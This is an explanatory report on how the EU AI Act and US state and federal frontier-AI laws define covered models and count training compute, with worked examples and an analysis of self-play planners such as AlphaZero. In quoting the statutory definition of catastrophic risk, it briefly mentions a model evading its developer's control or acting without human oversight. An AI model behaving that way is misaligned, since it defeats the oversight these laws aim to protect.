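# How frontier AI laws would classify systems built on other architectures

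## Which laws define frontier AI, and in what words?

Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. In 2026 nearly all of them are large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text, and now also from images, sound and computer code. People use them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, passed laws that put special duties on the companies behind these models. For instance, a company may have to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident to a state agency within 72 hours.

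Frontier AI laws define the few models they cover, out of many thousands, using general phrases such as "broad data set" and "significant generality", together with the number of computing operations used to make the model. None of the definitions names language models, but the phrases were written with them in mind. Developers are also working on very different kinds of AI systems, and whether the laws cover those systems depends on how the phrases apply to them.

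### Models, training and parameters

In engineering, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The function contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which output each input produces. California's statute, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, similarly defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter adjusted through training.

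A language model's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across trillions of words. Developers usually then train the model further. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the parameters shift to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

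All of this consists of additions and multiplications, and their total number is the model's training compute, written in FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary language model engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations. The three figures that matter in the laws are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. With 17 trillion tokens of training text, a model reaches them at about 1 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters respectively.

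### The definition in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 is the American template for frontier AI laws. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the Act originally applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million in compute. Amendments replaced that test with California's. Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and the codified text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)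 Act* (2026) gives an effective date of January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, although many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's law firm summary, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template", to which Illinois added a compulsory independent audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, attributes the convergence to politics, since the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that passed were modest and close to what the industry already did.

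The shared definition has two layers. The statutes first define a "foundation model" and then pick out the "frontier models" among them by training compute. Together the layers make five tests, and a model has to pass every one:

1. "an artificial intelligence model"
2. "trained on a broad data set"
3. "designed for generality of output"
4. "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks"
5. trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations"

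New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same words as California's text for all five. The engrossed version (the text with a chamber's amendments included) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does too, except that it defines "artificial intelligence" but not "artificial intelligence model", a gap that could matter for systems with unusual components.

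The tests require different kinds of evidence. The second depends on what data the developer used, the third on what the developer set out to build, and the fourth on what somebody could make from the finished model. Only the fifth is a measurement. California and New York define "property" and "affiliate", but not "broad", "generality" or "distinctive". This hardly matters for a chatbot, since a model that has been trained on much of the internet and can discuss nearly anything passes under any reading of those words. But people could reasonably disagree about whether a system passes if its data set is large but uniform, or if it does many things within a single field.

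The compute test counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A developer that uses 8×10^25 operations on a first run and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1×10^26 in total, which exceeds the threshold even though neither stage would alone. The phrase "integer or floating-point" covers the two formats in which chips handle numbers, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in whole-number arithmetic.

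These laws can apply to a developer before its model exists. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that plans a training run of 2×10^26 operations is therefore covered from the first day of the run. The engrossed Illinois bill covers a developer that "initiates the training" of a frontier model, but it does not mention intended computing power. In all three states, the heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

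The purpose of these laws is easiest to see in another defined term, "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
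- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" already contains the words "frontier model". A system that fails any of the five tests therefore cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense, however much harm it might do, and its developer owes none of the duties that depend on the term. The definitions do not exempt a model that meets the tests but is shown to be harmless, nor do they cover a dangerous model that used less compute than the tests require. The Illinois bill does encourage frontier developers, without requiring them, to report safety incidents that involve foundation models outside the frontier category.

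### Two proposals in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before formally introducing a bill, according to Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies the states' three-part definition of a foundation model word for word and sets the same compute threshold. Unlike the states, it limits "artificial intelligence model" to a set of parameter values that a machine learning process has calculated. It also counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company has more than $50 million in revenue.

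The draft could affect the state definitions in another way. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the three state laws, points to a clause that would preempt (override) for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill in July, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it is a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. The bill again requires a broad data set, designed generality and adaptability (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It adds a sixth condition, that somebody makes the model available or uses it "in interstate or foreign commerce". The Constitution gives Congress power over that kind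 of commerce, so the condition is probably there to establish Congress's authority to pass the bill, and it would exclude few real models. Unlike the states' financial tests, the bill's tests count spending on AI development as well as revenue, and they set separate tiers for "large" and "very large" developers.

Both federal texts, like the states, add the compute used for later changes to a model's total. The states call these changes "material modifications", while the federal texts use "substantial modification" and define it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing a model weight, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That definition fits the compute count badly, because releasing weights uses no training compute and a long stretch of further training might not change how the developer deploys the model. Most further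 training would still go into the total, because the count names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The posted copies of several of these texts misprint the threshold. New York's has "10º26", the Illinois bill and the June draft have "1026", with the exponent dropped to the line, and the FRONTIER Act has "10✖26", which read literally is 260 operations. The intended figure is clearly 10^26, as in California's text, since each of these bills copies the rest of the sentence from there.

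Neither proposal had become law by mid-September 2026. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, and was still pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

### The European Union's two steps

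The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers far more than frontier AI, and most of its rules apply to "AI systems" according to their use, for example in hiring or medical devices. A separate chapter applies to general-purpose AI models and classifies a smaller group of them as models "with systemic risk".

For the first step, Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" however its provider places it on the market, and can be integrated by other developers into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", the method by which language models learn from raw text without human labels, but the words "including where" make this an example rather than a condition. The definition excludes models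 that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The European test differs from the American one in two ways. It does not require a broad data set, and Article 3(63) refers to what a model can competently do, while the state laws refer to what its developer designed it for. A model designed for one job that turned out to be good at many could meet the European definition and fail the third American test.

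"Significant generality" is no easier to measure than "generality of output", so the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on it, with an annex on how to count training compute. Under the guidelines' "indicative criterion", a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier working paper had set the figure at 10^22, and the final version, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) dates to July 18, 2025, raised it tenfold. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the new level and another 126 that might reach it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

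Because the criterion is only "indicative", a model can meet it without counting as general-purpose. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists models that stay outside the category even above 10^23 FLOP because their purpose is so narrow: one that only transcribes speech, one that only fills in missing parts of an image, and one that sets lyrics to music but needs the user to supply them. Under the guidelines, a model that misses the criterion, because it used less compute or produces something other than language, images or video, can still count as general-purpose in exceptional cases if it shows the generality and competence that Article 3(63) describes. The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, and courts decide what Article 3(63) means.

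The second step starts from "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve. Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to these capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Unlike the American definition of catastrophic risk, the article gives no figures for deaths or damage.

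Under Article 51, a model belongs in the category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest this presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk even though it passed the threshold, according to the summary in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The model stays in the category until such an argument succeeds.

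The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness's timetable. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, or models developed solely for scientific research. The American state laws can apply earlier, from the start of a training run, and New York and Illinois require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

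The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main effect was to postpone the rules for many high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates at December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to the recitals, codes of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can follow voluntarily to show compliance, no longer need formal approval through an implementing act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 3 now has new entries for small and mid-sized companies and a longer definition of "safety component", while "AI system" keeps its 2024 wording. The wording of Articles 3(63) to 3(65) and 51 above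 comes from the 2024 Act, and the 10^23 criterion comes from the 2025 guidelines, which Orrick expects to change as the technology does, so anyone applying them should first check for a later version.

### South Korea's test for systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also has a compute test, but applies it to AI systems rather than models. Article 32 puts safety duties on the operators of systems whose cumulative training compute passes 10^26 operations, a threshold set by presidential decree. A system can contain several models and the ordinary software that connects them, so the Korean wording, on its face, leaves more room than the American or European wording to add up the training compute of separate parts.

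### Conditions and presumptions

The American and European definitions both combine a description with a number, but the number does different work in each.

| Law or proposal | Status | Category | Training compute | Effect of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | Necessary condition |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended March 2026, effective January 2027 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | Necessary condition |
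| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, effective January 2027 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | Necessary condition |
| EU AI Act, first step | Duties since August 2025 | General-purpose AI model | More than 10^23, plus language, image or video output | Indication only |
| EU AI Act, second step | Duties since August 2025 | Systemic-risk model | More than 10^25 | Presumption the provider can rebut |
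| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | Necessary condition |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee, September 2026 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | Necessary condition |

A few hypothetical language models illustrate the last column. Each is trained on broad text, designed for general use, and sold in both California and the EU. If one of them took 3×10^26 operations to train and ranks among the best in the world, every law in the table covers it.

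If a more efficient developer got the same abilities from 5×10^25 operations, the three state laws would not apply, because the model would use too little compute to meet one of the definition's five tests, and the definition does not consider ability. In the EU, the model would use five times the compute at which systemic risk is presumed. It would therefore fall in the systemic-risk category unless the provider could rebut the presumption, which would be hard for a model as capable as the best.

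If the model had the same abilities but was trained with 8×10^24 operations, the European presumption would not apply either. The model could still belong in the category, because the legal test is its capabilities, and compute is only evidence of them. But someone would have to show through evaluations that the model matches the most advanced ones, or the Commission would have to designate it.

In the reverse case, a developer uses 2×10^26 operations to train a model that turns out no better than those of several years earlier. Under EU law, the provider can use the test results to request release from the systemic-risk duties. Under California law, the model is still a frontier model, whatever its test results.

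## How can an unbuilt system be tested against a legal definition?

Developers already have to classify models that do not exist yet. Under California law, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate training compute before the main run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to do a "threshold analysis" of whether the statute applies to them. An analyst can do the same for an unbuilt system if its description includes the facts the legal tests depend on.

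### The procedure

The analyst starts by writing a specification of the system. For the state laws, it must cover what data the developer trains on, what the developer intends the system to do, what other people could adapt it to do, and how many operations training takes. For the EU tests, it must also cover the system's actual abilities and the kind of output it produces. The analyst can assume that every hypothetical developer has more than $500 million in revenue and customers in all the jurisdictions, so that company size and location never decide the result.

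Next, the analyst applies each test separately and records "yes", "no" or "unclear". Because the specification fixes the facts, "unclear" can only mean that the statute's words allow two reasonable answers. For example, one reader might call a data set of ten billion road photographs broad because it is so large, while another might call it narrow because every picture shows the same kind of thing.

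The state law covers a model only if it meets all five tests, so a single "no" rules it out. If at least one answer is "unclear" and none is "no", the overall result is unclear. In the EU, compute alone never settles the result, because the compute figures are only an indication and a presumption.

The last step is to compare the classification with the law's purpose. The definition is over-inclusive if it covers a system that does not pose the risk the law was written to address, and under-inclusive if it leaves out a system that does. The analyst should finish the classification before judging the danger, since anyone who already thinks a system is dangerous will be tempted to read "broad" or "generality" generously.

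### The harm the laws address

The American statutes target "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*) and Illinois (Illinois General Assembly, Public Act 104-0538) use the same definition as California.

Besides causing enough harm, the incident must take one of the three listed forms: help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or escape from control. Suppose a model runs a chemical plant, misreads a pressure gauge and causes an explosion that kills 80 people. On a plain reading, the accident falls outside the definition, because nobody made a weapon, a mistake of this kind is not murder or assault, and the model did not evade anyone's control.

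The statutes also exclude three kinds of risk: risk from information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and risk of harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third exclusion could matter for any system in which a trained model is only one component.

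The definition of catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models, so an analyst who used it literally would never find the law under-inclusive. The analyst therefore has to replace "frontier model" with "the system" and ask whether the system could cause harm on the scale the definition sets and by one of the routes it lists.

The findings at the start of California's bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe the purpose more loosely. The legislature was concerned about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" of advanced AI systems, which might include the chemical plant accident. Where the findings and the definition differ, the definition is the safer guide because developers' duties depend on it.

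In its findings, the legislature also states a second aim, "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledges that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. Some under-inclusion is therefore deliberate. But this concession mentions only foundation models, so the findings do not show that the legislature considered other kinds of dangerous systems and decided to leave them out.

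The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is also circular, and the same approach works for it. It covers a wider range of harms. If millions of employers screened job applicants with a model that discriminated against some applicants, the model could significantly affect fundamental rights without causing any deaths. The definition is narrower in one respect, because a dangerous system that only one laboratory ever used might not meet the condition that the risk can spread at scale.

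### Counting the operations

The first of two methods for estimating training compute is the rule of thumb for language models, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission recommends it for some large "dense" language models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For those, N should be the number of parameters active for each token, since the others aren't used in the computation. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which is negligible for large models with short inputs but grows with the length of the text.

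The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform in theory, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. The guidelines give the example of a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Each processor has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training takes about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

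The hardware method is more useful for unfamiliar architectures because it works for any program that runs on known chips, whereas the six in the first formula comes from how a neural network processes and learns from each token. However, the hardware method counts everything the chips did during the period, including work that the law might not treat as training, so the analyst has to decide what to leave out.

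The state laws have only a short rule for counting compute, which adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original training run. The European guidelines are much more detailed. For the systemic-risk threshold, a provider should generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", with listed exceptions.

| Computing spent on | State laws | EU guidelines |
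|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data (training examples made by an AI model) | Not mentioned | Counted, including discarded examples |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not mentioned | Need not be counted |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Not mentioned | Counted |
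| Training the parent model in distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | Not mentioned | Need not be counted |
| Training a separate model that scores the main model's attempts | Not mentioned | Need not be counted |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not mentioned | Need not be counted |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Not mentioned | Need not be counted |

Gaps in the state laws can change whether a model passes the threshold. If a developer spends 3 × 10^25 operations generating synthetic text and 9 × 10^25 training a model on it, the total under the European rules is 1.2 × 10^26. Under the state laws, the model passes the threshold only if generating the text is part of "computing for the original training run". Similar doubts arise for a system that generates its own practice games or continues to learn after its release.

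A legislature can address such a question directly, as New York did for distilled models. Its original RAISE Act had a separate provision for them, but the 2026 amendments removed it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model now has to meet the ordinary test.

The rule on later modifications also raises the question of whose computing counts. If a start-up spends 10^22 operations adapting another company's frontier model, the result may still be a frontier model, because the model's total can include the original training run. But the start-up is probably not a frontier developer, because it has used only a ten-thousandth of the computing needed to meet that definition in California and New York.

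In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run, and excluding all later training. They argued that the evidence linking compute to ability came from pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute, and that developers would otherwise have to repeat the calculation for every new version. The highest figure they knew of for fine-tuning was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training.

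Their second argument has weakened because developers have since used much more reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) calls reinforcement learning the dominant method for getting models to benefit from extra computing at run time. The robotics model had already suggested that the proportions typical of language models might not hold elsewhere.

### A control case

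It makes sense to try the procedure on the kind of model the laws were written for before applying it to unfamiliar systems. If it gave an unclear answer there, we would learn little from an unclear answer for a robot.

The control model is a language model with 10^12 active parameters. Its developer trains it on 2 × 10^13 tokens of web pages, books and computer code, and sells it as an all-purpose assistant. The first formula gives:

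6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

| Test | Relevant fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence model | It infers from a prompt what text to produce | Yes |
| Broad data set | The text covers most subjects and many languages | Yes |
| Designed for generality of output | The developer intends it to answer almost any request | Yes |
| Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | Other companies can adapt it for law, teaching or programming | Yes |
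| More than 10^26 operations | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| EU: general-purpose model | It generates text and used 1,200 times the indicative 10^23 | Yes |
| EU: systemic risk | It used 12 times the 10^25 at which the presumption applies | Presumed yes |

The first test is easy to pass because the definition is broad. California and New York define an artificial intelligence model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Because a model is defined as a "system", it could include more than a single neural network.

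The result also fits the purpose of the laws. A model that is trained on much of the scientific literature and can write software could foreseeably help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Its developer might have safeguards against both, but under the European guidelines safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties, not a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk category.

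The hardware formula can be used to check the compute figure. Under the guidelines' assumptions about the H100, 1.2 × 10^26 operations take about 67 million chip-hours, or 56 days on 50,000 chips. At 40% utilisation instead of 50%, the same chips would perform only 9.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, and the model would no longer be a frontier model in any of the three states.

Developers near the threshold therefore need a good estimate. The European guidelines accept an estimate accurate to within 30%, which for the control model means anything from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the European threshold, but it includes the American one. The state definitions contain no margin of error. After training, the developer can calculate a better figure from its records of the tokens processed, but the duties may have begun before then.

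### Why the laws use training compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend compute as an indirect measure of risk. Language models trained with more compute tend to have a lower "loss", meaning they make smaller errors in predicting text. This relationship is regular enough that researchers describe it with equations called scaling laws. Models with a lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage, either because people misuse them or because more people depend on them when they fail.

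Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". Some abilities get worse as models grow, others seem to appear suddenly, and the danger from a given ability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

They favour compute as a measure anyway, mainly because it is practical. A developer can estimate compute before training but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Cloud companies can verify how many chips a customer used without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. At the paper's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the control model would cost about $84 million in computing alone. California's statute similarly requires the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether developers can work out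 their status before training, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Heim and Koessler also argue that the measure is hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute to avoid the law will usually get a worse model. But they limit this claim to "a given model architecture and training algorithm", so equal compute does not imply that two systems with different architectures are equally capable or equally dangerous. They warn that compute would become less useful as a measure if a training paradigm other than deep learning emerged, although they expect any such change to be gradual.

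Compute could be a poor proxy for what a different kind of system can do. A more efficient design might match the control model's abilities with a hundredth of the compute, and the state laws would not cover it. Another system might use 10^26 operations to become very good at forecasting the weather without becoming any more able to help with a cyberattack. A system that learns by trial and error in a simulated factory does not predict text, so scaling laws for language models cannot be used to estimate its abilities.

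This problem already arises with specialised biology models. Heim and Koessler report that tools for tasks such as predicting protein structure generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used the 10^26 figure before the state laws did, set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns more generally that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a definition built on several layers of proxies can easily stop serving its purpose.

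Even among language models, training compute is an incomplete measure of capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that requires 10^26 training operations if a model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or try many answers at run time. None of the thresholds the paper surveys includes this inference compute.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks their limited purpose, which should be only to act as an initial filter before evaluations determine which precautions a model needs. This is a reasonable defence of the European presumption, since the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but a weaker defence of the state laws, under which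 a model below 10^26 operations never reaches the evaluation stage.

### Limits of the exercise

No court appears to have interpreted the frontier definitions as of December 2026. The nearest case, *xAI v. Bonta*, concerns another California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI lost a ruling on March 5, according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*. An appeal decision was expected later in 2026, according to CAIDP's background page on the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. Even a final judgment would probably do little to clarify what makes a data set "broad" or a model "designed for generality".

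A "yes" or "no" in these tests is therefore a prediction about how a court would read the words. When a statute leaves a term undefined, American courts usually begin with its ordinary meaning, then look at context and purpose if that does not settle the matter. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines are a better basis for prediction because the Commission follows them when enforcing the rules, although they do not bind the courts. Predictions about Illinois law are less certain because the enacted text still does not define "artificial intelligence model".

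Another weakness of hypothetical systems is that their author can choose the facts to suit a conclusion. An author could give a dangerous robot 9 × 10^25 operations to show that the laws miss it, or 2 × 10^26 to show that they cover it. Neither example would reveal anything about robots, because the result depends on the chosen amount of compute. To test whether the descriptive words cover an unfamiliar architecture, the analyst should set its compute safely above the threshold, base its other features on systems that developers have built, and then change one feature at a time. If the result changes when the training data becomes more varied, for instance, the classification depends on the word "broad."

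## Would a planner trained by self-play be covered?

A self-play planner is a program that chooses actions by looking ahead at what might follow and learns by practising, often against itself. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi without studying any human games, and it beat a champion program in each. Unlike a language model, it gets its training data from its own play and outputs moves instead of sentences, and the legal definitions are vague on both points.

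### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move (p) and a prediction of the final result (v), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
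2. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs 800 simulations from that position. Each one follows moves that have high probabilities, good predicted results and few visits so far, until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates its averages for the moves that led there.
3. The program chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited it. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result (z).
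4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit frequencies (π) and its predictions come closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays the next games.

The fourth step minimises this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third penalizes large parameters (θ), and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty.

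Suppose the network at first gives a knight move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move leads to good positions and uses 400 of its 800 simulations on it. The training target for that move becomes 50%. After training, the network will give the move a higher probability, so the search will try it sooner and have more simulations left for looking further ahead.

AlphaZero began with random parameters and was given only the rules. It learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network on them. AlphaZero then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72.

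So many chips went to self-play because each training example takes a lot of computation to produce. One position requires 800 simulations, each with up to one evaluation by the network, while learning from that position takes about as much computation as three evaluations. If the network learns from each position once, self-play takes more than 250 times as many operations as learning.

A first-generation TPU performs at most 92 trillion operations per second, so the hardware formula gives a total of roughly 7.5 × 10^21 operations for 5,000 of them running for nine hours at 50% utilisation. These are integer operations, which the state laws count in the same way as floating-point ones. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of models, also reports integer operations for some older systems. One published estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing predecessor that trained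 for much longer, is about 2 × 10^23 operations, which is still only 1/500 of the American threshold. Such estimates normally include self-play.

### Classifying the chess player

A chess-playing AlphaZero meets California's definition of an "artificial intelligence model", as reproduced by Counsel Stack, because its moves influence a virtual environment, the board. It fails the other descriptive tests. It trained on 44 million games, all of them chess, it outputs one of 4,672 encoded moves plus a predicted result, and nobody could adapt it to much besides chess. The state laws would not cover it even if its developer had used 10^27 operations to train it, but a definition based on compute alone would.

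The European Commission reaches the same result in its guidelines, which give a model trained specifically for chess or video games, using 10^24 operations, as an out-of-scope example. The model isn't general-purpose because it can't generate language, or images or video from text, and can perform only a narrow set of tasks. Both results fit the purpose of the laws, since a chess program can't help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer.

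AlphaZero's training method is general, but the laws classify the trained model, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters every time. AlphaZero's reputation for generality may therefore cause confusion. The original paper's title calls the algorithm "general", and *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong" (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

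### From one game to many worlds

AlphaZero needs the exact rules of a game to look ahead, and most practical problems don't have them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor that removes this requirement by learning its own model of the environment. One part of MuZero turns an observation, such as a picture of the screen, into an internal state. Another predicts the next state and any reward after a possible action, and a third suggests actions and estimates how well things will go. The search runs inside this learned model. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

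The method also works without an opponent. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes a version of AlphaZero for single-agent tasks. The network predicts future rewards instead of a win or a loss, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a related approach to prove mathematical theorems.

A planner could therefore practise almost anything a computer can simulate. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that this does not mean one trained model can apply what it learned from one task to another. DreamerV3, for example, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but it learned a separate model for each.

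Several recent systems do share one set of parameters across many worlds:

- *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model that learned from 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms than that of models trained from scratch.
- The agent in *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, plays a range of 3D games. In unfamiliar worlds it can teach itself new skills, while other Gemini models set the tasks and score its attempts.
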